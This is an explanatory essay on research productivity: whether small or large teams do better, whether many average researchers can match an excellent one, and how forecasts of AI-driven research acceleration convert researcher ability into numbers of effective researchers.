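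Reference lists and teams have both grown over the decades, so large teams could look less disruptive because more of their papers are recent. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk partly addressed this problem in 2023, when they reported a long decline in disruption. They compared real citations with randomly rearranged ones that kept each paper's number of references, and the decline was larger than the rearranged citations could explain. This supports the decline over time but doesn't settle the effect of team size. Petersen and his co-authors reanalysed that effect, allowing for longer reference lists, and found that it was very small and that disruption rose with team size above about eight authors. The claim that small teams are more disruptive is therefore much less secure than the original result suggests.

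### AI and the size of research teams

AI could make research teams larger or smaller. In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie (2026) models a laboratory with one leader, who supplies judgement, and a staff who do the "execution", such as running experiments, writing code and collecting data. As AI takes over more of the execution, research becomes cheaper and the laboratory does more of it, but each piece of research needs fewer people.

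The laboratory's output is:

output = C^(1−β) · X^β

C is the leader's judgement, X the amount of execution and β the elasticity of output with respect to execution. Fourie's benchmark value for β is 0.6, so doubling execution under the same leader multiplies output by about 1.5, close to what Cook and colleagues found for doubling the size of a group. Doubling the leader's judgement while execution stays the same multiplies output by only 1.3. But in this model a laboratory with a better leader also takes on more work, so doubling the leader's judgement doubles output if the laboratory can expand freely. This proportional scaling follows from the equation Fourie chose and is not an empirical finding.

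The table shows how the laboratory changes if AI can eventually do all the execution at a tenth of the cost of human staff. Every quantity except the share is relative to a laboratory without AI.

| Share of execution that AI does | Total execution | Staff besides the leader | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 24 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| 93% | 93 | 6.5 | 15 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 | 28 |
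| 100% | 316 | 0 | 32 |

The staff grows until AI does about 93 per cent of the execution, then shrinks until only the leader is left. In fields where people must do more than about 7 per cent of the execution, such as most laboratory sciences, the staff never shrinks. These figures depend on the prices of staff and AI staying fixed, and on AI supplying none of the judgement. If AI could also choose what to study and evaluate the results, the leader's attention would no longer limit the laboratory's output in the same way.

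Fourie expects teams to peak first in algebra and number theory and in theoretical computer science, where none of the work is physical. He estimates the date from the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. His median date for the peak is early 2027 if researchers adopt AI immediately and mid-2028 if adoption takes time. If AI ends up doing between 80 and 100 per cent of the tasks it could do, the chance of any peak is only about even.

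The model predicts that, before the peak, teams will grow faster in fields with less physical work. Fourie tested this with 36,186 preprints by 2,279 lead researchers and found no detectable difference up to December 2025, or in provisional data up to June 2026. He attributes this to slow adoption of AI agents. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026, only 20 per cent regularly used agents for coding, and use had surged only since late December 2025. Because teams form well before their papers appear, he does not expect author counts to respond before the second half of 2026.

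## Can many average researchers do the work of one excellent one?

Ten average researchers can replace one excellent one in some kinds of work but not others, depending on how their contributions combine. Suppose an astronomy project has 10,000 photographs of galaxies to classify. An average researcher classifies 100 a day, and an excellent one classifies 1,000 just as accurately. Total output is the sum of everyone's classifications, so ten average researchers finish in ten days, the same time the excellent one would take.

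If knowledge adds up the way galaxy classifications do, the number of researchers needed to match a more productive one equals the ratio of their productivity. Bertolotti and colleagues estimated a 29-fold gap between professors near the top of their field and those near the bottom, so 29 professors near the bottom would match one near the top.

Many average researchers often can't do the work of one excellent one. A chemist looking for a drug needs one compound that works, and a hundred poor compounds don't add up to a good one. In work like this, output depends on the best idea anyone has. A space telescope, by contrast, needs every part to work, so the weakest step largely determines whether it succeeds.

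### When only the best idea counts

*Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) points out that most organisations looking for something new would prefer 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one to 100 good ones. This gives a large group an advantage, because the more ideas it produces, the better the best one is likely to be.

The size of the advantage is easy to calculate if the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far the best of n independent ideas lies above the mean, in standard deviations:

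expected best ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

The exact values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* agree closely with it for up to 200 ideas. In the next table, each researcher has one idea. The last column shows the factor by which a group would have to grow to gain as much as it would if everyone's average idea improved by one standard deviation.

| Average researchers | Expected best idea, in standard deviations above the mean | Increase in headcount worth as much as a one-standard-deviation gain in ability |
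|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 11 times |
| 100 | 2.5 | 26 times |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | about 50 times |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | over 90 times |

If an excellent researcher's ideas are on average 2.5 standard deviations better than an average researcher's, one of her ideas is typically as good as the best of 100 average researchers' ideas. Matching a researcher whose ideas are 3.9 standard deviations better would take 10,000 average researchers.

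The number of average researchers needed to match an excellent one also depends on how many ideas each person has. If everyone has ten, a researcher whose ideas are on average one standard deviation better matches 11 average researchers, and one whose ideas are two standard deviations better matches nearly 300. An excellent researcher might instead have more varied ideas. If hers are no better on average but vary twice as much, the best of her ten is as good as the best from about 57 average researchers.

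These numbers rise so steeply because very good ideas are extremely rare in a normal distribution. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2021) gives a general theorem relating the best draw to the number of draws and the shape of the distribution's upper tail. If quality follows an exponential distribution, which has a fatter tail than the normal, a gain of one standard deviation has the same effect as having about 2.7 times as many researchers, whether the group has ten members or ten thousand. If it follows a power law with an exponent of 2, making everyone's ideas twice as valuable has the same effect as having four times as many researchers, also at any group size. The number of average researchers who equal an excellent one therefore depends on the shape of the upper tail, which nobody has measured for research ideas.

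*A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) treats applied research as repeated draws from a distribution, with the researcher keeping the best draw. Its example is a sugarcane station in Barbados, where breeders began crossing plants at random and testing the seedlings in 1880. In 1929 they also began choosing parents with the traits they wanted. Over the next ten years, the random programme tested about 13,000 seedlings for each commercially successful variety. The directed programme tested 1,800 for each of its first five successes and 2,700 for each of the next nine.

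The directed programme found 14 varieties with about 33,000 seedlings. At the random programme's rate, finding that many would have taken about 182,000, more than five times as many. Part of the difference came from knowing which plants to cross, and part arose because the random programme had already found its easiest successes. It released ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912 but only one between 1914 and 1928.

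### Different ideas and a way to choose between them

The best-of-n calculation assumes that ideas are independent, but researchers who have read the same papers tend to have similar ideas. Suppose half the variance in quality is common to everyone's ideas, perhaps because they all use the same method. The best of 1,000 ideas is then only about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, no better than the best of 56 independent ones.

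The calculation also assumes that someone can recognise the best idea. Girotra and colleagues tested this with 44 students, who worked in groups of four to invent products for other students. Each group had half an hour to think of ideas and five minutes to rank its best five. Outside panels then rated all 443 ideas for business value and for how likely people were to buy the product. The correlation between the groups' rankings and the panels' ratings was below 0.2.

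If a group chooses among its ideas using a score that has a 0.2 correlation with their true quality, it gains a fifth of what it would gain by choosing perfectly. Even 10,000 average researchers would pick an idea less than 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. A single researcher whose average idea is one standard deviation above the mean would beat them without choosing among her ideas. With perfect judgement, four average researchers could match her, but at a correlation of 0.2 it would take about two million.

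The students had little time and could not test their products. A mathematician can check a proof, and a sugarcane breeder can weigh the harvest. Adding more researchers makes up for lower ability much better when such tests are easy and reliable.

How a group organises its work also affects how much it gains from having more people. The students produced about three times as many ideas, and better ones on average, when they worked alone for ten minutes before meeting than when they worked together throughout. Ideas that built on the one before were, if anything, slightly worse than others.

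### When every step has to succeed

The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded because one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, failed in cold weather. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, uses the accident to introduce a model of work in which a mistake in any task can ruin the product. Leaving out equipment and a constant, output is:

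output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the share of the product's value that remains after one worker's task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5 per cent chance of ruining the product or a guaranteed loss of 5 per cent of its value. The formula multiplies the q values together, as Shockley's model does with a scientist's skills, but here the factors belong to different people. Improving any step helps, whereas with a true minimum only improving the weakest step would, but a q of zero anywhere makes the output zero.

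Small differences in reliability become large differences in output. The next table treats q as a worker's chance of doing a task perfectly. It compares teams whose members all have a q of 0.9 with teams whose members all have 0.99.

| Tasks in the project | Chance of success with q = 0.9 | Chance of success with q = 0.99 | Weaker teams needed to match one stronger team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 6 |
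| 50 | 0.5% | 60% | 180 |

Kremer assumes that no number of mediocre workers can replace a good one within a single team. Two mediocre chefs do not cook a better meal than one good chef. But he allows firms to repeat the whole process as often as they like. Applying this to research, the last column gives the number of weaker teams that would together have the same chance of at least one success as a single stronger team. With one person per task, 60 less reliable researchers could do the work of ten reliable ones on a ten-task project. On a 50-task project, it would take 9,000 to do the work of 50.

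Repeating a project with many teams helps only if one success is enough, the teams fail independently, and someone can tell which project succeeded. It is also very expensive when each attempt needs its own telescope. The gains from greater ability are limited in this model too, because perfect workers on a ten-task project would succeed only about 11 per cent more often than workers with a q of 0.99.

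The model predicts that able people will work together. Suppose two workers have a q of 0.9, two have a q of 0.5, and each project has two tasks. Pairing like with like gives a total output of 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while two mixed pairs give 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. A weak colleague reduces output more when everyone else is good, so firms with able staff will pay the most to avoid one.

When a job is a sequence of tasks and workers can discard failures along the way, the most able people should do the last steps, because a mistake there destroys the most earlier work. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he added the face and hands. Average researchers can therefore save an excellent one a lot of time, but they cannot replace her.

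### Strong and weak members of real teams

In 2019 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones tested how individual records combine in *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention*, using 24 million research articles and 3.9 million American patents. They gave each person an index of how often others cite their work, allowing for who their co-authors were. They then estimated which kind of average of the members' indices best predicted citations to a team's work:

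team impact = β × [(a₁^ρ + … + aₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ)

Each a is one member's index, β accounts for the general advantage of teamwork, and ρ (rho) sets how much weight the strong and weak members each get. Two researchers with indices of 10 and 40 illustrate the effect of ρ, before the result is multiplied by β.

| ρ | Kind of average | Result for indices of 10 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | Maximum | 40 |
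| 1 | Ordinary average | 25 |
| Close to 0 | Geometric average | 20 |
| −1 | Harmonic average | 16 |
| Very large and negative | Minimum | 10 |

The estimates were typically close to the harmonic average, so the weaker members predicted a team's impact better than the stronger ones did. For a pair of researchers with indices of 10 and 40, doubling the weaker one's index would raise the harmonic average by 67 per cent, while doubling the stronger one's would raise it by only 11 per cent. The citation advantage of teams shrank as the gap between members widened. Researchers also tended to work with people whose records resembled their own, as Kremer's model predicts.

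Adding more people with the same index does not change any of these averages, so a larger team can help only through β. If teamwork doubled citations, a team of researchers with an index of 10 would still receive only half as many citations per paper as one person with an index of 40. This comparison leaves out that the team might write more papers, because Ahmadpoor and Jones were predicting the impact of each paper.

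The result may exaggerate how much a weak colleague holds back a strong one. A famous professor's paper with an unknown co-author may be a student's project that the professor spent little time on. Its low citation count would then reflect the professor's limited effort as well as the student's record.

Citations also measure only part of what an able researcher contributes to a team. *Two sides of the same coin*, a study of patent teams, reports that teams with a star inventor produced patents with more technological impact but less novelty. A group of average inventors might therefore be a poor substitute for a star if the aim is impact, but a better one if the aim is novelty.

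### Why AI researchers' pay differs a hundredfold

AI companies pay a few researchers as if many average ones could not replace them. According to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), the best-paid researchers at leading AI companies earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues and perhaps over a hundred times as much as the average AI postdoc. Its rough estimates range from about $50,000 a year for a postdoc to over $30 million for a superstar.

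These gaps in pay are not good evidence of equally large gaps in ability, because pay need not be proportional to ability. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained why in 1981. Epoch AI describes two conditions for his "superstar effect": one person's work can reach a large market, and quantity cannot easily make up for quality. A team of slower runners could not have replaced Usain Bolt, for example. He won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, little more than 1 per cent of his time, yet few people remember who came second.

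The number of people one worker can serve varies greatly between occupations. Epoch AI cites American data in which an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers. An AI researcher's improvement to a model can reach all of its users at once.

Suppose an AI company earns $10 billion a year from a model and has room for one more researcher. An ordinary candidate would raise earnings by 1 per cent, or $100 million, and would work for $300,000. Another candidate is 30 per cent better and would raise earnings by $130 million. Hiring her gains the company an extra $30 million, so competition from other companies could push her pay up to $30.3 million. She would then earn about a hundred times as much as the ordinary candidate for being 30 per cent better. But if two ordinary researchers could together raise earnings by 2 per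 cent, the company would do better to hire them for $600,000.

Epoch AI argues that it is hard to replace one excellent AI researcher with many average ones, because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run. In its example, a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three, and a "merely very good" researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all get the same two insights. Superstars have better research taste, meaning they are better at choosing experiments and learning from them.

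The example depends on the very good researchers all thinking alike. If each learned from a random two of the ten experiments, two of them would together get 3.6 insights on average, more than the superstar's three. But if their task was to choose which ten experiments to run, and only 20 per cent of their choices produced an insight, they would get about two insights however many of them shared the task.

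Companies may also be paying for things other than ability. Epoch AI notes that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and many manage teams. A company that thinks it is in a race for an enormous prize may pay a lot to improve its chances slightly, and it may also misjudge how much researchers differ. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure the real gap in ability.

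Economists also disagree about how much Rosen's theory explains. *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* (Perri, 2012) argues that large differences in earnings can arise without Rosen's conditions, and that small differences in quality may not produce such large differences. *Substitution and Superstars* (Perri, 2014) adds that total earnings rise so steeply with talent in Rosen's model because more talented people produce more. So someone who earns a hundred times more than a colleague may be only slightly more able, but the pay gap doesn't show that.

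This matters for counts of researchers that use pay to measure ability, such as Bloom and colleagues'. Someone who earns $30 million would count as thirty colleagues who earn $1 million each, even if she is only 30 per cent better than each of them.

### Converting ability into headcount

A forecaster can treat a gain in ability as equivalent to extra researchers when average researchers could do every part of the work and their results can be added together. Classifying galaxies meets both conditions. So does a lot of routine programming and measurement, as long as coordination doesn't use up the time that extra people add.

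Ability can also be converted into a number of researchers when they each try different ideas and an easy test identifies the best one, but the conversion rate may depend on the size of the group. If the quality of ideas is normally distributed, a one-standard-deviation gain in ability helps a group of ten as much as having 11 times as many researchers, and a group of a thousand as much as having about 50 times as many. A forecaster who measured the rate in a small laboratory and applied it to a large company would greatly underestimate the value of ability there.

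No number of average researchers can replace an excellent one when a necessary step is beyond all of them, or when they would all make the same mistake. Many projects combine a step beyond average researchers with routine work. Suppose only an excellent researcher can design a certain kind of experiment, so average researchers can't complete any projects without her. Working alone, she completes one project a year, spending a fifth of her time on the design and the rest on routine measurements that would take an average researcher twice as long. If eight average researchers take the measurements, she can design five experiments a year and the group completes five projects.

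No fixed number of "effective researchers" can describe this group, because what each person adds depends on who else is in it. The eight average researchers complete no projects by themselves, but they add four a year when they work with the excellent researcher. She completes one project a year alone and five with their help.

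## What do models of AI takeoff assume about better AI researchers?

Most models of AI takeoff convert ability into a number of "effective researchers" at a rate that is largely guesswork. That rate can determine whether a forecast shows AI progress speeding up or slowing down. Some newer models instead include a separate term for research judgement, or limit AI to the tasks it can do.

### The feedback loop

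In these models, the feedback loop runs mostly through software, because better software gets more research out of the same computers. Chan and colleagues point out that earlier technologies had similar loops, since better computer chips run better tools for designing chips. But AI systems could eventually do all of the research themselves.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with a hypothetical company whose AI systems each write one paper a month. The company starts with one system, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of its software. The same computers can then run two systems. The pace of further doublings depends on how many papers each one takes.

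| | Papers needed for the first three doublings | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Progress slows in the top row because the problems get harder faster than the workforce grows. It accelerates so much in the bottom row that the model would reach infinite efficiency after eight months, although physical limits would stop it before then. If each doubling needed exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling would take two months.

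The general condition follows from the equation for growth in the section on whole fields. Suppose AI systems supply all the research effort, and doubling the software's level, A, doubles the number of effective researchers. The number of researchers is then proportional to A, and leaving out a constant:

growth rate of A = A^(φ−1) · A^λ = A^(λ − (1−φ))

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than 1 − φ, or equivalently, if the return to R&D, r = λ/(1−φ), is above one. This holds only if nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, limits progress.

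r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. If λ is 0.6 and 1 − φ is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last. If both numbers are half as large, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time.

Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below one. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, yet software becomes about 30 times as good within a year. If r is instead 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, so the second takes 19 days and the third takes 12. Both calculations leave out duplicated work.

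### Estimates of r for software

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collect several such estimates, most by Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
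| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency improvement of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision, which is closest to today's leading AI systems.

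These estimates count researchers without adjusting for changes in their ability, a weakness that Eth and Davidson acknowledge. In the earlier example with perfect hiring, 18 times as many researchers had only 5.7 times the total productivity. If average ability fell that much here, an r of 1.4 measured from headcount would be about 2.3 after correcting for ability. The true correction is probably smaller.

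The estimates also measure only efficiency, so they leave out most of the value of new capabilities, which Eth and Davidson consider much more important. To include these, they count an improvement as a doubling of software if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would. This definition makes κ equal to λ. They guess that capability gains could double r, and that improvements made after a model's initial training could double it again.

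Their best guess for r is about 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a company whose hardware stops growing, because some past software improvements may have depended on more computing power for experiments. The lower range includes both acceleration and slowdown.

### Turning better software into more labour

Tom Davidson's earlier model of takeoff, from 2023, also covers hardware research and spending on computers. It divides AI research into many tasks. As training uses more effective computing power, AI systems take over a larger share of these tasks, where they count as additional researchers. A parallelisation penalty reduces the value of each further researcher. Better AI therefore speeds up research by doing more of the tasks and supplying more labour for them.

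Davidson and Houlden look more closely at what happens after full automation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model combines cognitive labour, L, with computing power for experiments, C. Leaving out constants, and writing β for 1 − φ, software S improves at the rate:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · (L^α · C^(1−α))^λ

The model assumes that computing power stays fixed and that cognitive labour is proportional to the level of software. The elasticity of progress with respect to labour is α times λ. At their median values of 0.5 and 0.6, this is 0.3, so ten times as much labour makes progress only twice as fast. Dividing 0.3 by the median β of 0.25 gives an r of 1.2.

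Davidson and Houlden treat faster researchers differently from additional ones. They start with AI systems that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The additional copies get in each other's way, so they multiply the pace of progress by only 30^0.3, or 2.8. Faster thinking doesn't have this problem, and multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they make progress 15 times as fast. Surveys and other methods gave different figures, and the model uses a more cautious median of 8.

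Better researchers enter through the estimate of r. Davidson and Houlden start with the figure for computer vision and adjust it five times.

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after a model's initial training | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
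| No larger hardware on which to discover new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Easier improvements already made before full automation | 1.2 |

The doubling in the second row is the step from capability to research output. It means that if a company uses a twofold gain in training efficiency to train a more capable model, the gain has the same effect as two doublings of the number of AI workers. Davidson and Houlden base this estimate on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7 doublings, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5.

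The final r is proportional to the number of workforce doublings that a twofold gain in training efficiency is worth. With 1.7 doublings, r would be about 1.0, the dividing line between acceleration and slowdown. With 2.5 it would be 1.5, and with one it would be 0.6 and progress would slow down.

In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden check how much their result depends on the conversion by estimating r from only the efficiency of running AI systems. They get about 1 to 2 and conclude that r is fairly likely to exceed one even without capability gains. But this estimate leaves out the last three adjustments in the table, which together would reduce r by about 70 per cent, to between 0.3 and 0.6. The case for acceleration in this model therefore depends heavily on how much an increase in researchers' capability adds to research output.

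Davidson and Houlden let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress initially accelerates. They also estimate a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would.

Davidson accepts that perhaps no number of average researchers could match a genius, but he thinks converting ability into a number of researchers can still work for small gains in ability. In his example, either raising researchers' ability by one standard deviation or tripling their number makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If every further standard deviation has the same effect, someone 5.7 standard deviations above average speeds up progress tenfold. In the model, that person would be equivalent to about 500 average researchers, although 500 average researchers might achieve far less.

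He thinks two unrealistic assumptions in the model may roughly cancel out. One is that greater ability can be converted into a larger headcount, which is wrong for large gains. The other is that additional researchers remain useful without limit. This would be absurd for real copies, but it's reasonable if most of the "copies" stand for greater ability and greater ability keeps helping at the same rate. Whether it does is an empirical question that the model doesn't resolve.

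### More, faster and better researchers at one company

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates the effects of researchers' number, speed and ability separately. It accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI. One of its calculations starts with a leading AI company and replaces its staff with AI systems in several steps.

| Change | Effect on the speed of software progress |
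|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 times |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 times |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 times |
| The workers are less diverse, because they are copies | 0.25 to 0.95 times |
| All changes together | 26 times (range 8 to 139) |

The effects of speed and number imply elasticities of about 0.57 and 0.32, close to Davidson and Houlden's 0.5 and 0.3. Ability has its own line in the table, so the penalty for working in parallel does not apply to it. Copies of one excellent researcher have the same blind spots, and this loss of diversity could cancel much or all of the gain from ability.

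The figure for ability comes from a small survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times. Choosing better experiments would alone make research 3.25 times as fast.

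This question bears more directly on κ than most of the evidence on human scientists does, because it is about everybody improving at once. But the answers are guesses by a few acquaintances about a hypothetical company.

Giving ability its own factor matters most when additional researchers contribute almost nothing. Suppose a company gets ten times as many researchers, and then their ability doubles. The next table compares treating the doubled ability as another doubling of headcount with treating it as a direct doubling of the rate of progress.

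| λ | Progress with ten times the researchers | With doubled ability counted as headcount | With doubled ability as a separate factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 20 times | 20 times |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times | 8.1 times | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 2.5 times | 4.0 times |

When λ is 1, the two methods give the same result. When it is 0.3, doubling ability raises the rate of progress by 100 per cent under one method and 23 per cent under the other. Forecasts of takeoff usually involve enormous numbers of AI workers, and Greenblatt and Lifland's guesses about AI companies imply a λ of about 0.3 for workforce growth of that kind.

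### Research taste

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland and their collaborators replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, which gives research taste its own equation. The model measures taste as the value a researcher gets from each experiment. Progress depends on research effort, which is:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput, the rate at which a company runs experiments, depends on coding labour and computing power. Adding coders soon stops helping because there is too little computing power to run their experiments. Doubling taste always doubles research effort, and with it the immediate rate of progress.

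For this reason, the modellers expect research taste to drive most of any self-sustaining acceleration. They also consider taste a more natural unit than a number of parallel workers.

The model assumes that taste is lognormally distributed among human researchers. It sets the median at 1 and the 99.9th percentile, which is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, at 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.5.

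This spread is narrow. If taste varied as much as Bertolotti and colleagues' estimates of professors' productivity, the same researcher would have a taste of nearly 60. But those estimates also reflect advantages such as reputation.

The evidence that each standard deviation of ability has the same effect is a survey of twelve people. From their answers, the modellers calculated the ratio of the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researcher to the gain per standard deviation between the median and the top. The ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher was the best of 1,000 people and 0.95 if the best of 100. Their answers show no sign that ability matters less near the top, though twelve opinions can't rule it out.

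In the model, an AI system's taste rises by a constant number of standard deviations each time its effective training compute grows tenfold. Effective training compute is the computing power a company would need to train an equally good system with present-day methods. The modellers estimated the rate from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on other measures. With their median values, a tenfold increase adds about 1.4 standard deviations and multiplies taste by 1.8.

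Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* also discusses measuring ability by rank, in which a better AI system is comparable to a rarer human. It favors standard deviations because rank seems to understate gains near and beyond the top of the human range. In a normal distribution, going from one person in a thousand to one in a million adds only 1.7 standard deviations.

In the AI Futures Model, taste grows close to exponentially around the human range, then slows as it approaches a built-in limit. In the earlier forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the best possible selection of experiments would be at least 1,000 times as good as the best humans' selection, so such a limit might matter little at first.

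Taste alone can sustain an acceleration if it improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With the median values, each doubling of software raises taste by 0.248 doublings, while β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 0.315. Their ratio is 0.79, so if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research would take about 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

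The result is sensitive to the assumed gap between the top and median researcher. The next table varies only that gap and keeps the other inputs at their median values. The two alternatives to 3.7 are borrowed from Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures for overall research progress.

| Taste of the top researcher relative to the median | Return from taste alone | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
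|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.55 | 76% longer |
| 3.7 times | 0.79 | 20% longer |
| 6.25 times | 1.10 | 6% shorter |

The dividing line is a gap of about 5.3 times, and nobody has measured the gap well enough to say whether it is larger or smaller than that.

In the AI Futures Model, takeoff can be fast even if the return is below one, because computing power can also grow and coding can also improve. With Lifland's parameter values, the model gives a 26 per cent chance that AI goes from automating all coding to far surpassing humans at nearly every mental task within a year, and a 43 per cent chance that it does so within three years.

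### A median company and a real one

The figures of 2.5 and 6.25 times both come from the survey of eight people. The respondents compared a company made up entirely of median researchers with one made up entirely of the best, which gave the figure of 6.25. A real company already has some excellent people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that replacing its mixed staff with the best researchers would give half of that gain in logarithmic terms. The multiplier is then the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

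The choice between them affected Davidson's check of his own assumptions. The model he built with Houlden implies that ten times the effective training compute makes research four times as fast. To test this, he combined the survey with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute it takes to improve an AI from matching a weaker expert to matching a stronger one. Using the figure of 2.5, he got a speed-up of only 1.5 times.

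A commenter pointed out that 6.25 was the right figure. Copies of an AI system all have the same ability, so improving the system is like moving an entire company from the median to the top. Davidson agreed, and the corrected speed-up was 2.2 times.

| Speed-up of research from ten times the effective training compute | Implied r on Davidson and Houlden's other assumptions |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (survey figure of 2.5) | 0.35 |
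| 2.2 times (survey figure of 6.25) | 0.7 |
| 4 times (Davidson and Houlden's median) | 1.2 |

The correction doubles r but leaves it below one. It also removes the implication, which Davidson thought seemed wrong, that a company would gain more from running twice as many copies of an AI system than from doubling the effective compute behind it.

The check probably understates the value of ability, because Greenblatt assumed that companies would use part of the extra compute for more copies and faster thinking. The commenter also thought that a fourfold speed-up was within reasonable uncertainty. Even so, the best available survey gives a smaller return to ability than the model's median.

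Kokotajlo and Lifland's two models treat this distinction differently. Their earlier forecast assumes a real company is 2.5 times as productive as one with only median researchers, so its best people contribute a great deal. The AI Futures Model uses the company's average taste, which is only 9 per cent above the median under the assumed distribution. One critic objected that top researchers contribute more than an average suggests because they set the direction for everyone else. The modellers had intended to replace the average with something better but ran out of time.

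### Tasks that additional copies cannot do

Tadepalli objects to converting ability into headcount at all, and builds a model in which neither can replace the other. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. More copies help only with the tasks that AI can already do, so human researchers must do the rest.

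The tasks AI can't do limit total research output. With the values Tadepalli uses, if AI can do half of the tasks, even an unlimited supply of AI labour can raise output to at most about six times what the human researchers would produce alone. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Even when this limit is higher, the fixed number of computers available to do the additional work also constrains output.

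Self-sustaining acceleration then requires a return above one for both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide uncertainty. Acceleration occurs in 49 per cent of simulations, and efficiency has the lower return in 80 per cent of simulations.

This model defines AI capability by which tasks AI can do, and it either can or cannot do each one. An AI system's ability to choose better experiments than any human counts only if it saves labour on a task. The model therefore accounts for work that a weaker researcher cannot do, but not for differences in research taste.

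In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the whole economy rather than one company. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if the software loop could not do so alone. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to unlimited growth within six years. Tadepalli notes that they too model automation task by task, so the speed at which AI takes over tasks matters. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if this happens quickly enough.

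### Proportional to what?

Whether a model assumes proportional scaling depends on what counts as a doubling of ability. The next table shows the immediate effect of doubling different quantities on the speed of progress.

| Model | What doubles | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson's illustration | Number of AI systems, or an equally useful gain in capability | 2 times |
| Davidson and Houlden | Cognitive labour | 1.2 times |
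| Davidson and Houlden | Effective training compute | 1.5 times |
| AI Futures Model | Research taste | 2 times |
| AI Futures Model, through taste alone | Effective training compute | 1.2 times |

Eth and Davidson's illustration assumes, for simplicity, that research output is proportional to researchers' ability. The AI Futures Model assumes that output is proportional to research taste, because it defines taste as the value of each experiment. Davidson's 2023 model and his later one with Houlden assume that output grows less than proportionally with research labour, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Another reason in the later model is that experiments also need computing power.

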